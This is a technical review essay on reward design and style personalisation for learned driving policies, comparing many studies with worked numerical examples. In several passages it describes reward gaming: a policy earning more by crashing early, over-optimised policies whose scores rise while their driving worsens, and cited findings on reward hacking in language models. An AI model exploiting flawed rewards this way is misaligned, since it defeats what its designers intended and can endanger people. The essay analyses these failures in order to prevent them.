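An untrained policy may learn never to move if the collision penalty is large, so researchers might defend small penalties. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start from a policy that already drives well, or raise the penalty gradually during training. Fine-tuning towards a style always starts from a competent policy, so this defence hardly applies to it.

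Progress since 2021 has been modest. Abouelazm and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the rewards they reviewed still added up their terms. The only framework they found for validating rewards was the eight checks, which they consider hard to apply by hand. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a reward that accounts for risk cut the collision rate in dense simulated traffic from about 62% with simpler versions to 38.8%, which is still very high. Rewarding a particular way of driving also remains common. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, reward simulated cars for staying near the middle of the road, though they vary the size of the reward at random to get a range of drivers.

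Engineers often write rewards that misstate what people want. But someone who learns that a reward makes too many crashes acceptable has a reason to raise its collision penalty, and asking people which lane change they prefer won't show how large that penalty should be. Knox and colleagues recommend applying their checks to learned rewards too, and consider it unacceptable to trust such rewards blindly in driving.

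### Collisions that nobody labelled

The evaluators in the lane-changing study tended to leave possible collisions unlabelled. There may have been few such clips, because the base policy had already learned to avoid collisions. Either way, the reward model's training data contained little or no dangerous driving marked as bad, and the explicit 10-point penalty was gone.

This matters most for the aggressive style. Suppose a reward model has learned from ordinary clips that aggressive evaluators like short distances, and gives a lane change at distance $d$ metres the probability

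$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d-40)/10}}$$

of being "preferred". This is 0.27 at 50 metres, 0.73 at 30 and 0.88 at 20, which fits what the evaluators said. At 10 metres it is 0.95, the best score so far, although a car doing 60 km/h behind a stopped vehicle covers those 10 metres in 0.6 seconds. Only clips of near-misses that people had rejected could teach the model that the score should fall again at very short distances.

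Even if evaluators labelled every clip, they would have trouble judging the risk of rare accidents. A policy that crashes once in 1,000 lane changes would produce about six crashes in 6,000 clips of one lane change each. Policies that crash once in 100,000 or once in a million lane changes would probably produce none, so evaluators couldn't use the clips to distinguish between them. Evaluators can recognise a crash, but they can't tell from a single clip how often similar driving would lead to one.

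Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DriveReward* that public driving datasets consist mostly of safe driving. This is good enough for imitation, but a reward model also has to recognise driving that the policy should avoid. They therefore add paths that the recorded driver did not take, including dangerous ones, and use a simulator to identify those that lead to collisions or leave the road. A large vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, judges whether a path runs a red light or crosses a solid line.

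Chen and colleagues then trained a much smaller model to predict these judgements from the front camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, a navigation instruction and the proposed path. It was right about collisions in 80.6% of test cases, compared with 64.2% for the best general model not trained for the task. Fine-tuning three planners with its scores raised their results on a standard benchmark by 1.2 to 1.6 points out of 100. They describe the results as comparable to those of rule-based rewards.

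The reward model learned about collisions from a hand-written rule, so its results are not evidence that human judgement can replace such rules. Its advantage is that it can score driving where nobody has mapped the positions of surrounding vehicles. But it was wrong about collisions in about one test case in five, too often for it to be a car's only protection.

Wang and colleagues kept two other protections, the frozen layers and a car-following rule (the Intelligent Driver Model). But a policy with frozen layers can still act differently, and the rule is not designed to stop a car from moving sideways into another vehicle. The researchers must not have relied entirely on the rule, since their simulation ends a run if the car hits the stopped vehicle.

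### When crashing early scores better

Dropping the collision penalty can encourage crashes, not just make the car indifferent to them. If the learned reward is negative at most steps, the policy can get a higher total reward by crashing and ending the drive early.

Suppose a drive lasts 25 seconds unless the car crashes, and the learned reward has no penalty for crashing. If the car receives −0.2 points a second, crashing after 5 seconds gives a total of −1 and driving on gives −5, so crashing gives the higher total. If it receives 0.2 points a second, the same crash gives 1 point and driving on gives 5, so driving on gives the higher total.

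Comparisons between clips of equal length can't show which of these rewards is right, because the rewards differ by a constant 0.4 points per second, which cancels out of every comparison. Even if the evaluators answer every question carefully and consistently, and the model predicts all their answers, a car trained on one version of it could learn to crash.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on single clips instead, which does give its output a zero point. But the paper doesn't say which number from the classifier serves as the reward. Suppose the classifier gives the car's driving a probability of 0.45 of being "preferred". Engineers could turn that into a reward in at least three ways:

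| Reward used | Per second | Crash after 5 s | Drive on for 25 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "preferred" | 0.45 | 2.25 | 11.25 |
| Difference between the two outputs | −0.20 | −1.0 | −5.0 |
| Logarithm of the probability | −0.80 | −4.0 | −20.0 |

Only the probability makes driving on the better choice here, because it is never negative. The difference between the outputs is positive only when the classifier leans towards "preferred", and a policy at the start of fine-tuning may well drive in a way that the evaluators don't like. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is always negative, so it always favours a shorter drive.

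Restoring the old 10-point penalty solves the problem in the second row, where the crash would score −11, but not in the third, where the crash would score −14 and driving on −20. The penalty has to be larger than the points the car would lose by driving for the remaining 20 seconds, so the right size depends on the learned reward.

Another remedy is a small bonus for every step without a collision, which *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists among the terms in published hand-written rewards. If the drive ends on arrival, however, too large a bonus encourages slow driving. At 0.2 points a second, a 90-second trip earns 18 points and a 60-second trip earns 12.

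### Over-optimisation

Even with these problems fixed, a reward model will overrate some kinds of driving. Fine-tuning makes this worse because it pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. Too much fine-tuning leads to over-optimisation, where the policy's score rises while its driving gets further from what people wanted.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, explains why a reward model's average accuracy offers little protection. The model's errors may be small on the driving that evaluators saw, but training moves the policy towards driving whose reward the model greatly overestimates, even if the base policy hardly ever drove that way.

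*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible outputs, which could be three kinds of lane change. The base policy makes a good lane change 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature. If this feature is 1 for the bad lane change and 0 for the other two, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The model ranks the two common lane changes correctly but gives the rare, bad one the highest score.

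The formula for the best policy under a penalty on distance from the base policy shows what fine-tuning would do in this example. A lower penalty weight $\beta$ means optimising harder:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of bad lane changes | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

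Light fine-tuning helps because the policy mostly replaces the mediocre lane change with the good one. With harder fine-tuning, the score keeps rising even though the policy comes to use mostly the bad lane change, so the decline can't be detected from the score alone.

Experiments with language models show a similar rise and fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move from its base, given the number of comparisons behind the reward model. They derive an upper limit on the true improvement,

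$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the distance from the base policy, measured by KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread in true quality, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the base policy can't raise this limit but does risk over-optimisation. More comparisons help surprisingly slowly. With $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the part of the limit that depends on data by only 38%.

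To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters in place of human evaluators and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its choices. The results closely matched the predicted pattern. The numbers don't apply directly to driving, because the theory assumes that knowing the quality of one response doesn't help predict the quality of another. In driving it usually does help, since a lane change at 50 metres is usually about as good as one at 51.

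A more capable driving policy does not fix this either. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises earlier findings that more capable systems often exploit a faulty reward better, scoring higher on it while doing worse at what people wanted.

The best recent evidence from driving concerns a hand-written target. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, compared planners before and after reinforcement learning on a benchmark score that combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort. Two of the planners came out very differently:

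| | ReCogDrive-2B before | ReCogDrive-2B after | NoRD before | NoRD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Heading jitter in the plan (radians) | 0.50 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The score leaves out lane keeping and gives no weight to driving in the right direction. Zhu and colleagues shifted 42 paths sideways so that the car drove against the direction of traffic for 8.8 metres on average, and the score changed by about 0.00002. Jitter barely affects the score either, because a simulated controller smooths the plan before the benchmark scores it. In ReCogDrive-2B, the average peak acceleration in the plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the peak forward acceleration of the simulated car rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

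NoRD shows that optimising an incomplete score doesn't always damage what the score leaves out. It started from a much lower level, so it could gain simply by driving better. ReCogDrive-2B didn't get worse in every respect either, as its result on an extended version of the benchmark, which also counts lane keeping and direction, rose from 0.834 to 0.854.

These results show over-optimisation with hand-written rewards as well as learned ones, so it is not a general reason to prefer an engineer's formula. But an engineer can read a formula and notice that it has no penalty for driving on the wrong side of the road. Similar flaws in a neural network are harder to find, and evaluators may never have seen the driving that would expose them.

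### Adding the learned reward to the old one

The simplest reply to these problems is to keep the hand-written reward and add the learned one. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a simulated off-road robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. At every step the robot receives

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{human}}$$

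with $\lambda$ set to 0.1 or 0.2. The task reward keeps its large penalties for collisions and for leaving the area, and its large bonus for reaching the goal. People only have to teach the robot how to get there.

The human feedback consists of 350 comparisons, each between two paths with the same start, goal and obstacles. Evaluators also ticked the reasons for their choice, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The reward model learns to predict both the choice and the reasons, using a cross-entropy loss for each. The reasons help identify which feature of the preferred path the evaluator liked, which the choice alone leaves unclear.

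Nayak and colleagues also penalise large rewards and abrupt changes in reward from one step to the next, because comparisons don't determine the reward of each step. As a side effect, the penalty on large rewards sets the zero point, since it keeps rewards close to zero. This zero point is arbitrary too, but it matters less because collisions are penalised separately.

The human reward raised the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision from 67.5% to 77.5%. A further test, with different versions of the reward model, shows where the gain came from:

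| Training of the reward model | Success, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Success, $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Choices, with penalties on the reward | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Choices and reasons, with penalties | 78.3% | 73.3% |

Adding a reward model trained on choices alone brought no improvement over the task reward. The penalties on the reward helped at least as much as the reasons, and using the penalties without the reasons gave the best result. Three annotators who compared paths without knowing which policy produced them also liked the choices-only version least, picking it in 33% of comparisons at the lower weight and 23% at the higher one. The tests were small, with 30 runs per method in the main comparison, and a robot avoiding fixed obstacles is very different from a car in traffic. But the results suggest that a few hundred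 comparisons can be useful when the learned reward doesn't have to specify the whole task.

Adding the rewards together still allows style to outweigh safety. Suppose a pushier lane change earns 0.1 points more from the weighted human reward, and a collision subtracts 10. The policy then gains from the pushier lane change as long as it raises the probability of a collision by less than 0.1/10, or one percentage point. Lowering that threshold to one in 100,000 would require a penalty of 10,000 points. Knox and colleagues use the same calculation to check risk, and engineers who combine rewards should do it before training.

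Researchers working on large driving models have taken up similar ideas. *DriveDPO* (2025) criticises TrajHF for aligning style without explicitly considering safety, and adds fine-tuning that favours safer paths. *SafeAlign-VLA* (2026) sums rewards for path quality, reaching the goal, and staying close to a safe example and away from a dangerous one.

### Safety as a constraint

Engineers can avoid this trade-off between style and safety by training for the policy with the highest learned reward among those whose collision rate is at most some small number $\varepsilon$.

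One way to enforce the limit is a crash penalty whose weight adjusts automatically. The weight rises when the policy crashes more often than $\varepsilon$ allows and falls when it crashes less often. *IR³* (2026) proposes this mechanism for language models, to limit the reward they get from exploiting flaws in the reward function. Engineers then don't have to guess a fixed weight for every new reward model, which would be useful when each driver or style has a reward on a different scale.

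A limit on the crash rate only works if engineers can measure that rate. To be 95% confident that a policy crashes less than once in 100,000 lane changes, they would need about 300,000 simulated lane changes without a crash. The other vehicles in the simulator would also need to react as real drivers do.

Another approach, described by Abouelazm and colleagues, ranks the objectives in a fixed order of importance and sets a threshold for each, so that comfort matters only once safety is good enough. They also recommend "Rulebooks", which give some rules priority over others and look for the action that breaks the least important ones. In such a system, a learned style reward could be used to choose among the paths that satisfy the safety rules, but a high style reward could not make up for breaking those rules.

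Engineers can also add a safety filter that checks the policy's plans while the car is driving. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many current systems retain safety filters, but they list safety assurance during driving as an open problem. A filter can hide what the policy has learned. If a car-following rule always brakes in time during training, the policy is never trained on the results of driving too close, and it may depend on the rule without anyone noticing.

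None of these measures makes the style reward more accurate. A car could respect every safety limit and still over-optimise the reward, for example by staying so far behind the car ahead that even its cautious passenger finds the gap absurd. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that limiting how far the policy moves can't repair an unreliable reward, and that repairing the reward isn't enough if optimisation is too aggressive, so engineers need to do both.

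### New labels during training

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes does help correct mistakes in the reward, because the more the policy exploits a mistake, the more often evaluators see the resulting behavior. In the example with three lane changes, the bad one appears in only 4% of random pairs of clips from the base policy, but in 17% after light fine-tuning and 40% at $\beta = 0.05$.

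In their 2017 study, Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons throughout training. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the results were poor. In the video game *Pong*, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived also applies only when pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, so it doesn't cover engineers who pick clips because the reward model scores them suspiciously high.

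This takes more of people's time, and each new style needs its own rounds of labelling. It also fails if evaluators keep skipping dangerous clips. An evaluator who can't decide between two near-misses should be able to reject both, and a simulator can label actual collisions without human input. Huang and colleagues used a simulator this way for Gen-Drive. Evaluators could then spend their time on the acceptable clips, where the answer depends only on their taste.

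## From a type of driver to one driver

Each new style needs its own labels, so it matters whose style the car should learn. The target can be a class of drivers, such as aggressive, normal or cautious ones, or a point on a continuous scale, such as 0.4 where −1 is very cautious and 1 is very aggressive. It can also be one person, who may fit no class because they hurry through junctions but drive slowly on motorways.

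Researchers call all of these "personalised". Li and colleagues use the word in the new title of their TrajHF paper, though they fine-tuned the policy on clips of one style, aggressive driving. Wang and colleagues write that their lane-changing method can meet passengers' individual needs, but they trained one model for cautious evaluators and one for aggressive ones.

### Why a group's answers don't describe one person

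Suppose two evaluators both count as aggressive, but one wants the car to change lanes 35 metres behind the vehicle ahead and the other 15 metres. Each picks the clip closer to their ideal, so when both clips show distances between 15 and 35 metres, one evaluator picks the longer distance and the other the shorter. A reward model trained on both people's answers learns from these comparisons only that the distances are equally good. The fine-tuned car may then change lanes anywhere in that range, although each evaluator wanted a specific distance.

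Even the aggressive evaluators in the lane-changing study sometimes picked the more distant lane change. Those choices could come from one evaluator whose taste differs from the group's or from occasional slips by everyone, but a pooled model treats both as noise.

Training on one person's answers would solve this, but one person can't give many. In the study by Zhuang and colleagues, evaluators took roughly 18 seconds to choose between clips. At that pace, a car buyer could make about 50 choices in 15 minutes.

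Fifty answers are plenty to find a single number. If a passenger's preferred distance lies between 0 and 80 metres, a choice between 20 and 60 metres shows which half of the range it is in. Five such choices narrow it down to a range of 2.5 metres, provided the passenger answers consistently. But fifty answers can't determine the hundreds of weights in even a small neural network. Methods for learning one person's style therefore tend to use data from many people to learn how styles differ, and use the new person's answers only to place him or her among those styles.

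*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tested this idea on a chatbot's answers. The researchers first learned a set of features on which people's tastes differ. Each of 28 volunteers then made 15 choices between two answers, which the researchers used to estimate that person's preferences over the features. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers chose the personalised answer over GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. This result is encouraging for driving, where people can also supply only a few labels. But the volunteers never saw answers personalised for somebody else, so part of the gain may come from features that nearly everyone likes.

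### Three classes

Engineers can label far more driving if they settle for classes of driving style, because a computer can do most of the labeling. In *StyleDrive* (2026), Hao, Jing and colleagues sorted nearly 30,000 clips of real driving into aggressive, normal and conservative styles. The clips come from Singapore and the United States and show more than 16 drivers.

A detailed map first places each clip in one of eleven kinds of scene, such as lane following or a junction. A vision-language model then answers questions about the video, for example whether there is a vehicle ahead or the car is merging. Each clip gets two provisional labels. One comes from rules about speed, acceleration, turning and closeness to others, with limits that depend on the scene and how people in the data usually drive there. The other is the vision-language model's judgement of whether the driver seems cautious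 or assertive.

The final label is "aggressive" if either provisional label is, "conservative" only if both are, and "normal" otherwise. People checked borderline cases. Of the clips, 14.6% are labelled aggressive, 5.5% conservative and 79.8% normal, which Hao and colleagues consider typical of real driving. However, the rule for combining labels favours "aggressive". If each source's labels were 10% aggressive and 10% conservative, and the two sources were independent, the rule would label 19% of clips aggressive and only 1% conservative.

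Hao and colleagues added the labels to a planner's input as three numbers, a 1 for the class that applies and a 0 for each of the other two. Their best planner improved from 79.3 to 84.1 on a benchmark that they had adapted to reward the right style. Yet the same planner scored 83.9 when they set the label to "conservative" for every clip, and 83.0 when they set it to "aggressive", so most of the gain remained even when the label was usually wrong. The benchmark doesn't penalise excessive caution, which helps explain the score for "conservative" but not the one for "aggressive".

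The planned paths also came closer to the recorded ones, with the average error falling from 1.17 to 1.00 metres. Here the labels gave the planner information about the recorded path, because they describe how the driver drove in the same clip that the planner has to predict.

The labels can also reflect the traffic more than the driver. *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in clips where the car hardly moves, the label mostly depends on the scene. For example, a car in a queue looks patient whoever is driving. Hao and colleagues report that finer levels of style became ambiguous, so adding classes until each fits one person won't work. The labels are also assigned to clips rather than drivers, and a single driver may have clips in all three classes.

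### A sliding scale

STAGE, by Liu and colleagues, replaces the classes with a number for how aggressive an action is in a given situation. A network learns this number through the pairwise form of the cross-entropy loss, but the winner of each comparison is the more aggressive example, regardless of which one people prefer. The researchers wrote a rule to decide which example was more aggressive, so no one had to judge any clips.

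To make the number control the car, Liu and colleagues train a network with two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives the situation and the human driver's action, and compresses the action into the style number and a few other numbers. The other numbers capture variation unrelated to style, such as the steering needed to follow a roundabout. The decoder receives the situation and all these numbers and must reproduce the action. Since the pairwise loss ties the style number to aggressiveness, the decoder learns to drive more aggressively as the number rises. On the road, the car uses only the decoder. The passenger sets the style number with a slider from −1 to 1, and the other numbers stay at zero.

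In a simulator, the car planned to go faster at higher settings and to overtake in situations where it waited at lower ones. Over 20 random scenarios, the model safely completed an average of 92.1% of the distance, compared with 78.6% for a similar model with three classes and 62.1% for a version without the extra numbers.

The evidence that the style matches a human's is weaker. Liu and colleagues used STAGE's encoder to measure the style of human driving, fed those values to STAGE, and then used the same encoder to measure the driving it produced. This shows that the car follows the style values it is given, but a driver might disagree with the encoder's measurements. The people who supplied the training data had also been told to vary their driving, so the scale may reflect how people act out aggressive driving more than how they habitually drive.

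Liu and colleagues admit that the same setting can feel different from one scene to the next, so a passenger might have to keep adjusting it. A single number also combines habits that people may want to keep separate. If a rule adds points for speed and for closeness, a fast driver who leaves long gaps can get the same score, and so the same slider position, as a slow driver who follows closely. STAGE could in principle use several style numbers, but this would take more data than Liu and colleagues had.

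Zheng and colleagues offer several directions instead of one. Their "drivers" are six existing driving policies. For each one, they train a small add-on that shifts the planner's internal description of a scene from $h_0$ to $h_p$. The planner can then use

$$h_0 + \alpha\,(h_p - h_0)$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 for the original style to 1 for the full imitation. They can also blend the add-ons, for example 60% of one and 40% of another, without further training. The planner's benchmark score stayed above 0.90 at the settings they tested.

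They measure harshness on a scale where 0 matches recorded human driving and higher values mean harder acceleration, braking and jerk. The original planner scores 0.47. At full strength, four of the six imitations score between 0.05 and 0.17, and the other two score 1.97 and 3.24. None is gentler than the human recordings, so this selection offers little to a cautious passenger.

### Weights that the passenger can change

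The multi-objective method of Surmann and colleagues also avoids retraining. Passengers can change the weights on comfort, speed, efficiency and aggressiveness during a drive. Each training drive starts with randomly drawn weights, so the policy learns to drive for every mixture. A separate reward for the basics, such as following the route and not colliding, stays the same.

The critic estimates a future total for each objective separately, so the weights can change which action is best. In a made-up example, overtaking scores 5 for speed and 1 for comfort, and staying behind scores 2 and 3. If the weight on speed is $w$ and the weight on comfort is $1-w$, the weighted total is $1 + 4w$ for overtaking and $3 - w$ for staying behind, so the car should overtake if $w$ is above 0.4.

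The weights had clear effects in simulation. During one right turn, sideways acceleration peaked at 4.2 m/s² with all the weight on aggressiveness but only 0.9 m/s² with all the weight on comfort. More weight on speed significantly raised the average speed, and more weight on comfort reduced jerk. The car still drove poorly, completing 57% of its route on average, and the researchers left out traffic lights. The method can therefore adjust a policy, but nobody has shown that it works in a policy good enough for the road.

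*From Words to Wheels* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a slower method that trains new policies. The system first looks for a stored policy that fits a spoken wish such as "I'm going to be late for the date". In the background, a language model writes new reward functions and the system trains policies on them, in case one fits better. Ten volunteers compared the resulting car-following with that of a standard model in 1,000 trials. They thought it fitted the command better in 72% of trials and worse in 9.2%. However, a command like "Drive as fast as you can" means much the same whoever gives it, so the trials did not test how well the system fits a particular driver.

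Adjustable weights could suit an individual passenger if someone found the right values. Few passengers could say they want a weight of 0.3 on comfort, but they could choose between clips. In the example above, a passenger who picks the clip with the overtaking probably puts a weight above 0.4 on speed. A few more choices with different break-even points would narrow the range. Even then, the weights could describe only people whose tastes fit the four objectives engineers wrote.

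### A vector for every driver

Drive My Way, by Wang and colleagues, uses a network to learn how drivers differ. The network gives each driver a *vector*, a list of numbers that the policy receives along with the camera image. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. Each then drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals.

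One network turns the questionnaire into a vector, and another does the same with a stretch of driving. For a stretch driven by person $m$, the loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z_m,\,b)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,\text{sim}(z_j,\,b)/\tau}}$$

where $b$ is the vector of the driving, $z_j$ is the questionnaire vector of person $j$, and sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The constant $\tau$ sets how much small differences count. This is a cross-entropy loss for guessing whose driving it is. With three drivers, similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and $\tau = 0.2$, the right driver gets a probability of 0.80 and the loss is 0.23. Training brings each person's two vectors together and pushes other people's away.

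After this, a new user only has to fill in the questionnaire. But two people who give the same answers get the same vector, however differently they drive.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy with group-relative advantages, rewarding it for acting as the driver had acted. They also made up examples by pairing drivers with very different vectors and rescaling one driver's actions to suit the other. If the first driver's average throttle is 0.6 and the other's is 0.3, the recorded throttle should be halved. The paper's formula inverts this ratio, which would make the gentler driver's car accelerate harder, so it is probably a mistake.

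For in-the-moment instructions, the reward is a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and comfort. GPT-5 proposed weights and limits for each instruction and scenario, and experts revised them. When the weights changed with the instruction, the car averaged 7.72 m/s under aggressive instructions and 6.18 m/s under conservative ones. With fixed weights, the speeds were almost the same, at 7.86 and 7.75 m/s. Aggressive instructions also lower the minimum time to collision that counts as safe. The car successfully completed 67.4% of routes under aggressive instructions and 71.6% under conservative ones.

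To test whether the policy had captured individual drivers, Wang and colleagues trained it on 25 of the 30 people. They report results for two of those drivers and two of the five left out of training. They sorted all the drivers into clusters by their recorded driving and checked whether the car's driving fell into the right cluster on twelve routes. Ten evaluators also rated, from 1 to 10, how similar the car's driving was to the driver's. For comparison, they built a version of the multi-objective method.

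| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 (new) | Driver 4 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right cluster, Drive My Way | 92% | 92% | 83% | 83% |
| Right cluster, adjustable weights | 42% | 58% | 25% | 33% |
| Rating, Drive My Way | 8.7 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Rating, adjustable weights | 5.1 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

Drive My Way did much better, but the adjustable version had only two weights, for speed and comfort, which the researchers estimated from each driver's records. Passengers who set the weights themselves might have got closer.

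The method is meant to learn individual driving styles, but the cluster test only checks for a type of driver. The ratings are more specific, but the ten evaluators weren't the drivers. They may also have judged largely by speed, since the policy drove at about 8.5 and 8.8 m/s for two of the people and 5.6 and 6.4 m/s for the other two. In a harder test, evaluators would match each car to its driver among people who drive at similar speeds.

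### Fifty drivers on the same roads

Dong and colleagues built a benchmark called Person2Drive that treats every driver as a separate target. Fifty people drove the same four routes in CARLA, each about a kilometre long, with junctions, roundabouts and merging lanes. They drove two of the routes eight times and the other two twice. Each person therefore completed 20 drives, or about 66 minutes of driving, for a total of 55 hours across all drivers. The repeated drives show how much a person varies from one drive to the next on the same road.

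The researchers summarise a person's driving in a *style vector* of ten numbers. They started with a longer list of measures, including time to collision, lane changes per kilometre and forward acceleration. For each measure, they compared every driver's average with the median driver's, then kept the ten measures where the results varied most. This selection favours measures that separate these 50 people, whether or not a passenger would notice the differences.

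Personalisation then takes three steps:

1. The researchers train a base policy on a public driving dataset. It is a diffusion planner of the same general kind as TrajHF.
2. They train a small network to predict the ten style numbers from a path and an overhead map of the scene. They call it a reward model, though nobody judged any clips for it. It estimates what the style is, and a planned path does well if its style is close to the driver's.
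3. They fine-tune only the output head, the last part of the planner, which turns its understanding of the scene into a path. The loss includes the squared difference between the predicted style of the planned path and the driver's actual style.

Because the reward model is a neural network, training can backpropagate this difference through it to the planner's weights without reinforcement learning. Comparing styles also avoids the weakness of TrajHF's distance-based reward, because a car that overtakes faster than its driver did can still have a similar style vector.

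### Measuring similarity

To compare two sets of drives, Dong and colleagues use a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is zero if the two sets have the same distribution of style vectors. For sets $X$ and $Y$,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Each bar means an average over all pairs. The function $k$ is close to 1 for similar vectors and close to 0 for very different ones. The similarity score is

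$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{MMD}}$$

A small example uses one measure, the following gap in seconds, and $k(x,y) = e^{-(x-y)^2}$. A driver keeps gaps of 1.0 and 1.4 seconds on two drives, and a car keeps gaps of 2.0 and 2.4 seconds. The average of $k$ is 0.93 within each set, counting each drive paired with itself, and 0.39 between the sets. MMD² is 0.93 + 0.93 − 0.79 = 1.07, MMD is 1.03, and the score is 0.49. If the car instead keeps gaps of 1.2 and 1.6 seconds, the average between the sets rises to 0.90, MMD drops to 0.25, and the score rises to 0.80.

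Because $k$ lies between 0 and 1, MMD can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$, so the lowest possible score is 0.41 rather than 0. A score of 0.68 therefore doesn't mean that two styles are 68% alike.

Fine-tuning changed the average score between car and driver as follows:

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.6410 | 0.6894 | 0.6652 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the driver's own drives | 0.6425 | 0.7095 | 0.6760 |
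| Fine-tuning with the reward model | 0.6465 | 0.7135 | 0.6800 |

The car's driving moved closer to the individual driver's style for 84% of drivers on the first route and 76% on the second. The gains are statistically significant but small, and ordinary fine-tuning achieved nearly three quarters of the average gain without the reward model.

In a separate comparison, the method scored 0.7055, ahead of behaviour cloning (0.6811), preference learning (0.6796), training directly on the style vectors (0.6690) and inverse reinforcement learning (0.6591). Dong and colleagues don't explain why their method scored lower, at 0.6800, in the main test. The difference is larger than the gain from personalisation, so the ranking needs confirmation.

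They also fine-tuned one model for each of the three classes and gave every driver the closest one. These models scored between 0.61 and 0.62, below the 0.67 that the base policy scores without any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had made them less like the drivers. Dong and colleagues take the class models' scores as evidence against using classes, but something other than coarse labels may have gone wrong in the training.

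### How close is the copy?

Dong and colleagues also compared people with people, which gives the scores a scale. The distances below follow from the formula.

| Comparison | Score | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| A driver's own drives with one another | 0.941 | 0.06 |
| Two different drivers | 0.681 | 0.47 |
| Base policy and driver | 0.665 | 0.50 |
| Personalised policy and its driver | 0.680 | 0.47 |

By these figures, the personalised car is about as far from its driver as a stranger is, but the figures aren't fully comparable, even though they come from the same formula. The first two rows compare humans with other humans, while the last two compare software with humans. Software may differ from every human in ways unrelated to personal style, such as controlling the pedals more steadily. The score also depends on the number of drives in each set, and the human figures aren't broken down by route.

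With that caution, fine-tuning seems to have brought the policy only slightly closer to the driver. A perfect copy would be about as close to its driver as the driver's own drives are to one another. The base policy was 0.44 short of that, and fine-tuning reduced the gap by 0.03, or about 7%.

An impersonal car might even have scored higher. If a car copied a randomly chosen member of the 50 on every trip, its overall driving would lie in the middle of the group, closer to each member than the members are to each other. If all pairs of drivers were 0.47 apart, this car would be only about 0.33 from each of them and score 0.75. A personalised car that scores 0.68 therefore probably still differs from human drivers in general, and engineers may need to fix that before its similarity to one person means much.

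Dong and colleagues note that the personalised models also differ from one another, with average scores of 0.638 and 0.672 on the two routes. They see this as a sign that the models learned something specific to each driver. On the first route, 0.638 corresponds to a distance of 0.57. All the models started from the same base policy, so they must have moved at least half that distance from it on average, or about 0.28. Yet their average distance from their own drivers fell by only about 0.01. If the scores are comparable, the models changed a good deal, but mostly not towards their drivers.

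A direct check would compare each model with all 50 drivers and count how often its own driver is the closest match, which would happen one time in 50 by chance.

### What would count as success

A similarity score is easy to compute and repeatable, but it can only reflect the measures that go into it. If a driver's most noticeable habit is slowing down early for roundabouts, and none of the ten measures captures this, a car could score well and still feel wrong to that driver.

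Human judgement could fill this gap. In a study with 50 participants, 76% preferred Dong and colleagues' personalised version to the base policy on one route and 72% on the other. If each participant gave one answer per route, that is 38 and 36 people, far more than expected by chance. The researchers conclude that the score agrees with how people perceive driving style. But they don't report what they asked participants, or whether each participant saw a model of their own driving or someone else's.

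The participants may also have preferred whichever car drove better. Fine-tuning raised the benchmark's driving score on these routes from 58.2 to 70.1 out of 100, while the success rate hardly changed. A car that handles a familiar route more competently would probably win most comparisons, no matter whose driving it had learned from.

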